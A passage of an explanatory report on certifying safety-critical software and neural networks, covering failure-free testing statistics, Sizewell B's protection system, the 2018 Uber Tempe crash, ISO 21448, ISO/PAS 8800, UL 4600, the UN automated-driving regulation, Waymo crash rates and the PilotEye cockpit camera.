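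Littlewood and Strigini applied this criticism to DO-178, which set no numerical target because the committee that wrote it did not trust the available methods of estimating software errors. They argued that aviation demanded a very low failure probability and then certified software on evidence that could not establish it. Regulators could reply that they had never demanded such a probability for software, because the FAA's figure of 10⁻⁹ does not cover software errors. But passengers are at risk from software errors as well as broken parts, and a limit derived from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft would have to include both.

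### Miles without a death

The same formula works for distance. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a report in the engineering press on a study by the RAND Corporation. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would need:

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

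A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that nobody may be able to judge the safety of driverless cars accurately until very many are on the road.

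A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. To have an even chance, it would need to be more than four times as safe. A developer who wanted to measure the death rate to within 20% would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer could make the equivalent claim about injuries after roughly 4 million miles. To extend it to deaths, the developer would have to assume that automated cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers. A car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving fast would violate that assumption.

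The formula also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Strigini states this condition explicitly in a defence of the RAND calculation, which Jones quotes in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Robotaxi fleets now accumulate miles far faster than the test fleets of 2016, but their developers keep changing the software and adding cities. Miles driven with earlier software count towards a claim about the updated version only if the developer can show that the update introduced no new dangerous errors.

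### Sizewell B: a modest claim

A car or flight control system has to work continuously, while a reactor protection system only has to respond on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Protection software is therefore much easier to test, because engineers can simulate one demand after another without waiting for the months between them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs per second would need a test lasting 1.14 million years. If the system received one input a month and each input still took a tenth of a second to test, the test would take 16 days.

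At Sizewell B, an English pressurised water reactor, the designers used this advantage and also claimed only modest reliability for the software. A British minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and a similar amount of configuration data. It had prime responsibility for safety during the first 30 minutes of an incident, while operators worked out what was happening.

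The two systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. The calculation, as ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) describes it, was typically:

10⁻³ (primary) × 10⁻⁴ (secondary) = 10⁻⁷ per demand

The software therefore had to meet a failure target of only 10⁻³, while the simpler hardware system had to meet a stricter one. Multiplying the two figures was easier to justify because a programming error in the software could not also be present in the hardware.

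The regulator would not accept even 10⁻³ without evidence. In October 1991, a minister stated that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes a "special case procedure" that the inspectorate developed for such software. The inspectorate eventually accepted the case, and the reactor started up in 1995.

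Part of the evidence was a statistical test. The final version of the primary system handled 5,000 simulated demands, which supported the claim of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*. The formula is the same as before, with the number of demands in place of hours. At 99% confidence, −ln(a) is about 4.6, so the test needed at least about 4,600 demands.

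| Claimed probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7 million | 30 million | 46 million |

For such a test to be valid, the simulated demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones, as in the study at the Advanced Test Reactor. Each test must also be independent of the others, which the engineers achieved by resetting the system each time. Testers also need a reliable way to recognise a wrong response, which was fairly easy at Sizewell B because every simulated accident should have made the system shut down the reactor.

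Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over from the inspectorate, still limits what plant owners may claim. Under its guidance to inspectors, which is not law, owners should claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 for a computer-based system unless they can justify a lower one. The lowest figure ONR considers justifiable for any single system is 10⁻⁴. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but it wants the main argument to rest on the quality of the development work and an independent team's examination of the finished software.

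### Whether a program has a failure probability

Some engineers object to assigning software any failure probability. They point out, and Butler and Finelli agree, that a program "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". On this view, asking for the probability that a program fails is like asking for the probability that a sum in a textbook is wrong, and engineers should look for the error and correct it instead.

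The other side, including the experts at the 2009 Brookhaven workshop, replies that the randomness comes from the inputs. A program may handle 999,999 of every million possible situations correctly and always fail in the other one. Nobody can predict when that situation will next arise, but it arises with some frequency, and the program fails with the same frequency.

A program's failure probability depends on its surroundings as well as on the program itself. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, a report by a British study group, gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996. Its guidance software came unchanged from the Ariane 4 and failed when the new rocket accelerated harder. The move to the new rocket had raised the software's failure probability from very low to almost 1.

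The sceptics also object on practical grounds. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to put probabilities on design errors, and fear that demanding such probabilities tempts companies to deceive themselves. Others have used the two 1993 papers to defend certification without numbers, arguing that regulators were right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ because nobody can demonstrate it. The standards also disagree. DO-178 offers no guidance on reliability models, while IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

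The study group considered whether engineers should aim for error-free programs, which would need no failure rate. Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but many serious errors are in the specification itself. The group did not believe that anyone could justify a claim of perfection, even for software of fairly modest complexity.

I think the argument about random inputs settles whether the probability exists, but it doesn't help to measure a very small one. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the sceptics that uncertainty remains whether or not anyone writes it down. They count it as a benefit when a calculation shows that the evidence for a flight control system is weak. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for all software. The limit depends on how simple the system is and how much evidence its developers can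 collect.

### Starting from more than ignorance

Engineers usually have evidence about a program besides its test record. They may have proved parts of it correct, or kept it so simple that several people understand all of it. Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines such evidence with test results. An assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as a 90% probability that the program has no dangerous errors. The analyst then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

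Suppose the program runs for T hours without failing, and the assessor wants to know the chance of a failure in the next T hours. There was a 10% chance that the program had errors, which would make it fail at some unknown rate. If the rate is high, the test would probably have revealed it. If it is very low, the program will probably get through the next period as well. The worst case lies between the two. If x is the chance that a faulty program survives T hours, the chance of a failure in the next period is:

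0.1 × x × (1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The highest value is 2.6%, when x is about 0.49. The observer who started with no opinion would have put it at 50%, so the prior evidence improves the result by a factor of nearly 20.

It helps much less if the test is short compared with the period of use. Suppose developers test the program for 10,000 hours and then install it in a fleet that will fly for 60 million hours. The test has a 99% chance of missing an error that causes a failure once in a million hours, and that error is almost certain to appear in service. The worst-case chance of a failure during the fleet's life is then 9.9%, almost the same as the assessor's initial doubt. To reduce it to 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure before the test began that the program had no dangerous errors.

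The method therefore suits a gradual introduction, in which a small fleet's safety record justifies a larger fleet. It is less suitable for learned components, because an assessor can't claim a 90% chance that a perception network makes no errors when its developers have measured an error rate of 1%. The assessor could state a belief about how rarely those errors cause harm, but would need separate evidence for it.

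### Simulation

Computers are now so much faster and cheaper that the number of test hours may no longer be the main obstacle. If a developer ran a flight control program on 10,000 computers, each running it 100 times faster than real time, three billion hours of testing would take about four months. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes how engineers could similarly run a nuclear plant's protection software on many simulated copies of its hardware at once.

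Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this progress in 2011, but warned that other doubts then become more important. The simulator might produce the wrong inputs, or the "oracle", the rule or program that marks each response right or wrong, might itself be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs once in 100,000 hours and causes a crash. That possibility adds:

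0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁹, and running the simulator for longer does not reduce it. To reduce it, the developer would have to compare the simulator with the real world, where data accumulate slowly. The problem is worse for a camera system than for a reactor, because a pressure reading is much easier to simulate than a wet street at dusk.

### Several versions of the same program

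If no single program can reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, several different ones might reach it together. If three programs each failed once in a million runs and their errors were independent, a majority vote between them would fail about three times in a trillion runs. The designer would then only need to show that each program fails no more than once in a million runs, which is possible to test.

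In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions from the same specification for a simple missile defence problem, and ran them all on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, according to Butler and Finelli's summary. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

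Programmers sometimes make the same mistakes, but that is only part of the explanation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each version fails on a tenth of them, while nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Independence would imply that two versions fail together once in a million inputs, but the true figure is:

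0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

This failure rate is a hundred times higher than it would be if the two versions failed independently, even though the two teams never influenced each other. It is still ten times lower than the rate for one version alone, so the second version is worth having. Two neural networks trained on similar pictures could easily have the same hard cases too.

Other researchers confirmed the result, although some disputed how much such experiments prove. Butler and Finelli thought that the experiments could disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but could never confirm it for very reliable ones. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, like the two brake channels in the earlier example, independence implies a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the designers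 might conclude that the versions were independent.

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what developers can claim without assuming that versions fail independently. Suppose three different versions each pass 5,000 tests of their own, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail. In the worst case, two versions share a single error, so all 10,000 tests on those two count towards finding it. The upper limit on the system's probability of failure, at 99% confidence, is then 4.6 / 10,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. This is half the limit for one version, whereas assuming independence would give a limit several hundred times lower than that for one version.

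ONR still considers it an open question whether two complex computer systems are independent. If a plant needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, the regulator expects a simple hardware system as the second line of protection, as at Sizewell B. It will consider two computer systems, but only as a special case with its own justification.

### Missing the same object in consecutive frames

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* judged in the 1990s that neural networks were not dependable enough for the most critical uses, partly because a system that keeps learning can lose its good behaviour. Developers can avoid that problem by freezing the network after training, but they still have to work out how its errors combine over time, so independence between errors matters even for a single network.

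Suppose a network in a car examines ten camera frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. One missed frame does little harm, because the car gets another look a tenth of a second later. Five missed frames in a row leave it blind to the pedestrian for half a second, in which it travels about seven metres at 50 km/h. If the misses are independent, the probability that any given run of five frames contains only misses is:

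0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

But consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the network misses a pedestrian because a parked van hides her legs or her coat matches the wall behind her, the same will usually be true a tenth of a second later. Suppose each miss makes the next one 90% likely:

0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

This is 66 million times the first answer. The network still misses 1% of frames, but the misses now come in runs averaging ten frames, and a new run starts about once every thousand frames. A developer who tests the network on unrelated photographs will measure 99% accuracy in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to test on continuous video and count how often the network loses a pedestrian for half a second or more.

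## Automated cars and hazards that arise without a fault

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The table is based on the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

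| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
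| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would move along that lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, but the software could have detected this only from her earlier positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

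The car was travelling at about 45 mph. Within the braking limits Uber had set, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left it enough room to stop.

Once the software detected the emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

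Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing one. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

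The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a fault tree built from broken sensors, failed processors and lost signals would have missed this accident. ISO 26262 also covers design mistakes, and an engineer might call the discarded positions a systematic error. But the software worked as its designers intended, and an analysis that starts with departures from intended behaviour gives engineers no reason to question that behaviour itself.

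### ISO 21448: hazards in the intended design

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise because a system is not good enough for its situation, even though every part is working. The standard distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification means that the developers specified the wrong behaviour or left something out, as Uber did with pedestrians away from crosswalks. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a classifier that keeps changing its label for an object.

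A shortcoming makes the system behave dangerously only when some feature of the situation, called a **triggering condition**, sets it off. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Developers have to search for such conditions systematically, and the standard sorts possible scenarios into four areas.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
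|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Change the design or restrict its use, then test the result | Confirm by testing that the system copes |
| **Unknown** | Search by driving and simulation, and show that the remaining risk is low | No action needed until somebody discovers the scenario |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas, especially the unknown one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario can be more dangerous than a thousand rare ones, so a developer who eliminates 90% of the known hazardous scenarios may remove very little risk.

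Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, more than half a million miles in total, and Uber had still not corrected the design. A person crossing away from a crosswalk was easy to foresee, so the scenario belonged in the known area from the start. It was harder to foresee that repeated reclassification would erase the record of the pedestrian's movement, and developers might have found this only by testing.

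### Setting and arguing an acceptance criterion

No developer can remove every hazardous scenario, so ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, which defines how much remaining risk is reasonable. Developers first screen each hazard using the severity and controllability scales from ISO 26262. If nobody would be hurt, or people could generally control the situation, they can document that and stop analysing that hazard. Otherwise they need an acceptance criterion, however rarely the situation occurs.

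The standard offers several grounds for choosing one:

- The new system is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- It prevents more harm than it causes, which the standard calls a positive risk balance.
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system adds very little to the death rate that people already face from natural causes.

An annex to the standard gives a worked example for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the vehicle brakes for no reason, which could cause a car behind to hit it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The criterion is that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers divide the annual number of such collisions by the annual distance driven to get the human rate, then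 calculate how far they have to drive without an incident.

Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision per million kilometres. By the formula for failure-free testing, a developer who wants 95% confidence needs about 3 million kilometres without a single unwarranted braking. This is stricter than necessary, because most false braking hurts nobody. If another car is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, the permitted rate of false braking becomes:

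10⁻⁶ / (0.2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre

That is once per 20,000 kilometres, which reduces the required test driving to 60,000 kilometres. This 50-fold reduction comes from the two percentages, so the argument is no stronger than the evidence for them.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises this part of the standard in detail. The annex assumes that such percentages are known from field data, but they can depend on the system itself. An automated car that mostly drives on motorways will follow lorries more often than one that avoids motorways, so it will more often be in the path of ice sliding off a lorry's roof. The example also considers only one dangerous behaviour at a time, but several can lead to the same injury, so their risks have to be added. The standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although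 many of its definitions rely on the term.

Putze and colleagues also object that the standard's initial screening ignores how often a situation occurs (its exposure), which they see as a step back from ISO 26262. Ignoring exposure does have one advantage, since developers can't avoid the analysis by describing a situation so narrowly that it looks rare. A greater weakness is that the standard lets developers evaluate every risk qualitatively, so a company can comply without stating a number.

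Companies that do state one have a strong incentive to reduce the test driving it implies. In research funded by the car supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to do so, including simulation, redundancy and statistical methods that use prior knowledge. All had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A draft ISO specification for automated driving nevertheless suggests that cars which drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver assistance. That would be affordable, but it is far less than the same calculation would require for a system with no attentive driver to correct it.

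As the Uber delay illustrates, a developer can nearly always reduce false braking by making the system slower to react, but this makes the car more likely to hit someone. An acceptance criterion for false braking is therefore safe only if there is also one for missed or late braking.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still covers the conventional hardware and software, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the models inside it, and developers pass the relevant safety requirements from the vehicle down to the AI system.

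A pedestrian detector can therefore inherit a requirement with an ASIL. The ASIL does not specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss, because its numerical targets cover only random hardware failures. Developers have to derive that limit from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already derived this limit, and argues that the older standards do not make that possible for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

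The largest addition requires developers to treat a dataset much like a safety-related part, with its own requirements, design, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. They link each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties a dataset should have and covers two of them in the most detail.

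**Completeness** means the data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. A dataset with no night-time images is incomplete if the car will operate at night. **Independence** means information does not leak from the training data into the test data. Developers violate it if they put consecutive video frames into different sets, because the network is then tested on images almost identical to those it learned from. Two widely used public datasets for automated driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, have places in common between their training and test data. When researchers separated the places, the measured performance of mapping systems dropped significantly.

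Some data requirements are much easier to check than to justify. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is a test set of at least 2,200 frames. If all 2,200 were independent and the network made no mistakes, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.14%. If they came from 22 video clips of 100 frames each, the set would still meet the requirement, but the evidence would be closer to 22 independent tests, and the limit would be about 13%.

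Even a sound test result may apply only to the conditions of the test. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), reviews earlier work on performance targets under ISO 21448. It finds that none of that work examined whether a target met in one condition is also met in another.

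ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to monitor the AI system in service and to approve it again after any modification. Re-approval could become the most expensive duty for a company that retrains its networks every few weeks.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, developed UL 4600 with the safety engineer Philip Koopman and published the first edition in 2020. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. According to ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the case must consist of explicit claims and contain essentially everything needed to assess safety. The standard also includes long lists of prompts on topics developers might forget.

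Underwriters Laboratories states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for performance and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting very different numbers of deaths. The standard, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Omitting such criteria is reasonable for a technology that nobody yet knows how to measure fully, but the public can learn little from a claim of conformity unless the company also publishes the argument behind it.

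The standard's most useful tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show during operation that a claim in the safety case is wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives as examples the number of pedestrians that a single sensor misses and the number of collisions. The first is an early warning, because another sensor will usually have detected those pedestrians.

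### One perception requirement, step by step

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyse a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software must recognise whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road running alongside for the motorway, the car may offer the feature on a road where it cannot steer safely. The authors work for the chip maker Qualcomm, and their figures are illustrative.

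The ISO 26262 analysis rates the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The result is QM, which means no special safety requirements. The analysis also leaves the driver responsible for using the feature in the right place.

Under ISO 21448, by contrast, the developer has to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. The paper assumes that this risk turns out too high and adds a requirement that the car confirm its location with several different kinds of sensor. Its example of an acceptance criterion is one undesired event per million kilometres.

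**ISO/PAS 8800** turns this into requirements for the learned component. The software must be right at least 99% of the time by day and night, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between kinds of area or between wet and dry roads. It must calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within a tenth of a second.

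The limit of one false classification in ten hours is far stricter than 99% accuracy, unless the errors come in long runs that the developer counts as one. At five results per second, the software produces 180,000 results in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. At 100 km/h, the vehicle covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so the limit allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres. The vehicle may have only one undesired event per million kilometres, so the developer has to show that no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to such an event.

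If a driver is present, part of that factor of 1,000 could come from the driver noticing that the car is not on a motorway. The Tempe crash is a reason not to rely too heavily on this.

**UL 4600** becomes relevant if the company later lets the car drive without supervision. The controllability rating would probably rise to C3, which would make the hazard ASIL A, and nobody would be there to notice the mistake. The safety case would need a claim such as "the car does not start driving itself outside its approved roads more than once per million kilometres". It would support this with separate claims about the maps, each sensor, the network's training data and the car's ability to stop safely, each with its own evidence. A suitable safety performance indicator would be the number of times the satellite position and the camera indicate different roads. If this happens far more often than the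 company assumed in the safety case, it has to revise its argument, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

### US rules: self-certification and crash reports

None of these three standards is law in the United States. Manufacturers there certify their own cars against federal tests, none of which measures how well a car drives itself. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that NHTSA's guidance gave no means of evaluating an automated driving system. The board asked the agency to require safety assessments from companies testing such systems on public roads. Some states had already written their own rules.

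The main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes. A Standing General Order, first issued by NHTSA in 2021, requires operators to report crashes that meet its criteria, including many with only minor damage. NHTSA can investigate an operator or order a recall if the reports point to a defect. The reports do not include the distance driven, so the agency needs other data to calculate a crash rate.

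In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend standards that assume a human driver, such as those on windscreen wipers and gear displays. These changes would make it easier to sell vehicles without manual controls, but would not add a test of the driving software.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules for fully self-driving cars, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026). The rules exist as two similar texts because countries belong to two different treaties.

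The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval, including those of the European Union, Britain and Japan. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, gives its number as 185 and lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles it covers. After adoption by the forum, governments have six months from the UN's formal notice to object, so the Regulation could not take effect before late December 2026. It will then apply to every party that has not objected or declined to apply it on that date (United Nations, 2026).

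The Global Technical Regulation is for countries under the other treaty, including the United States. A country that votes for such a text must consider adopting it through its own rulemaking but may decide against it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft took about ten years and is built around a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

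A manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises for the global text:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can carry out the whole driving task safely
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go on sale

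Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, wording that ISO 21448 also uses. Much therefore depends on how well each country's approval authority can judge a safety case. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of a regulator being outnumbered by the company whose assumptions it is supposed to check.

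ISO 21448 already has some legal weight in Europe through an earlier UN regulation, No. 157, on automated lane keeping. Putze and colleagues report that assessors under that regulation must be competent in ISO 21448, and that German law accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

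| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In the most severe category, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Although the count is small, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the upper end of the 95% confidence range, about 9 crashes, is 85% below the benchmark. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

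Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. They left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

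The choice of city has a larger effect. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. A percentage from one city is therefore a poor guide to results in another.

The most obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing itself. Independent researchers can check much of the work, because the company releases its mileage and the identifiers of its crash reports, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026) that some safety advocates still considered the data incomplete.

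Critics can also object that average human drivers include drunk and distracted people in old cars, and that a careful driver in a new car is harder to beat. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed the part about old cars using insurance claims from 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than all drivers. The benchmark in the table also does not adjust for the time of day, which affects crash rates.

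The total also combines many versions of the software, so it does not show that the next update will be safe. The results do not apply to other companies' cars, or to driving in snow or on motorways, for which this comparison includes little or no Waymo data.

Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in the places where they operate, and the difference is too large for any plausible correction to the benchmark to remove.

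Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national average for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet as dangerous as the average would have a 20% chance of recording no more than one death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 56% chance. One death more or less could change the conclusion. The national average also includes fast rural roads, so it may be the wrong benchmark for taxis on city streets.

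Waymo also provides indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But all of these crashes involved human drivers, so the simulation could not reveal a fatal mistake that only an automated car would make, such as losing the record of where a pedestrian had been a moment before.

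## Approving a neural network for the cockpit

A company must convince a regulator before it can sell a neural network for the cockpit, whereas Waymo could carry passengers without federal approval of its driving software and measure its crash rate in service. The best-documented attempt is PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of small aircraft about nearby traffic. Avidyne (2021), an American avionics maker, announced it with Daedalean, the Zurich company that supplies the neural network. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model. EASA is validating the application at the same time.

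PilotEye still appeared to be unapproved in early December 2026, as neither the companies nor the regulators seem to have announced a certificate. The last detailed account, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, dates from October 2025. By then the system had passed two of the four audits in the approval process, and the third had begun that summer. No regulator had approved a safety-critical AI product for civil aircraft at that point.

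The target date has slipped repeatedly. *Robust & Safe*, an early Daedalean roadmap, gave 2023, as did *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023). *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) reported an expected date of early 2025. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) quoted the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, as aiming for the end of 2025. In December 2025 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews (2025) reported that the deal would speed up military uses of the technology while civil work continued. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still included PilotEye among the products it covered in September.

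No accepted method existed for showing that a neural network complied with the rules, so the regulators had to decide what evidence to ask for while the company was producing it. The resulting delay is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

### What PilotEye does

Most traffic-warning equipment relies on radio signals from other aircraft. Gliders, drones, balloons and birds often send none, so PilotEye looks for them with a camera. EASA and Daedalean have published two joint reports on neural networks in aircraft. The first used a landing-guidance system as its example. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes how Daedalean's traffic detector works and analyses it.

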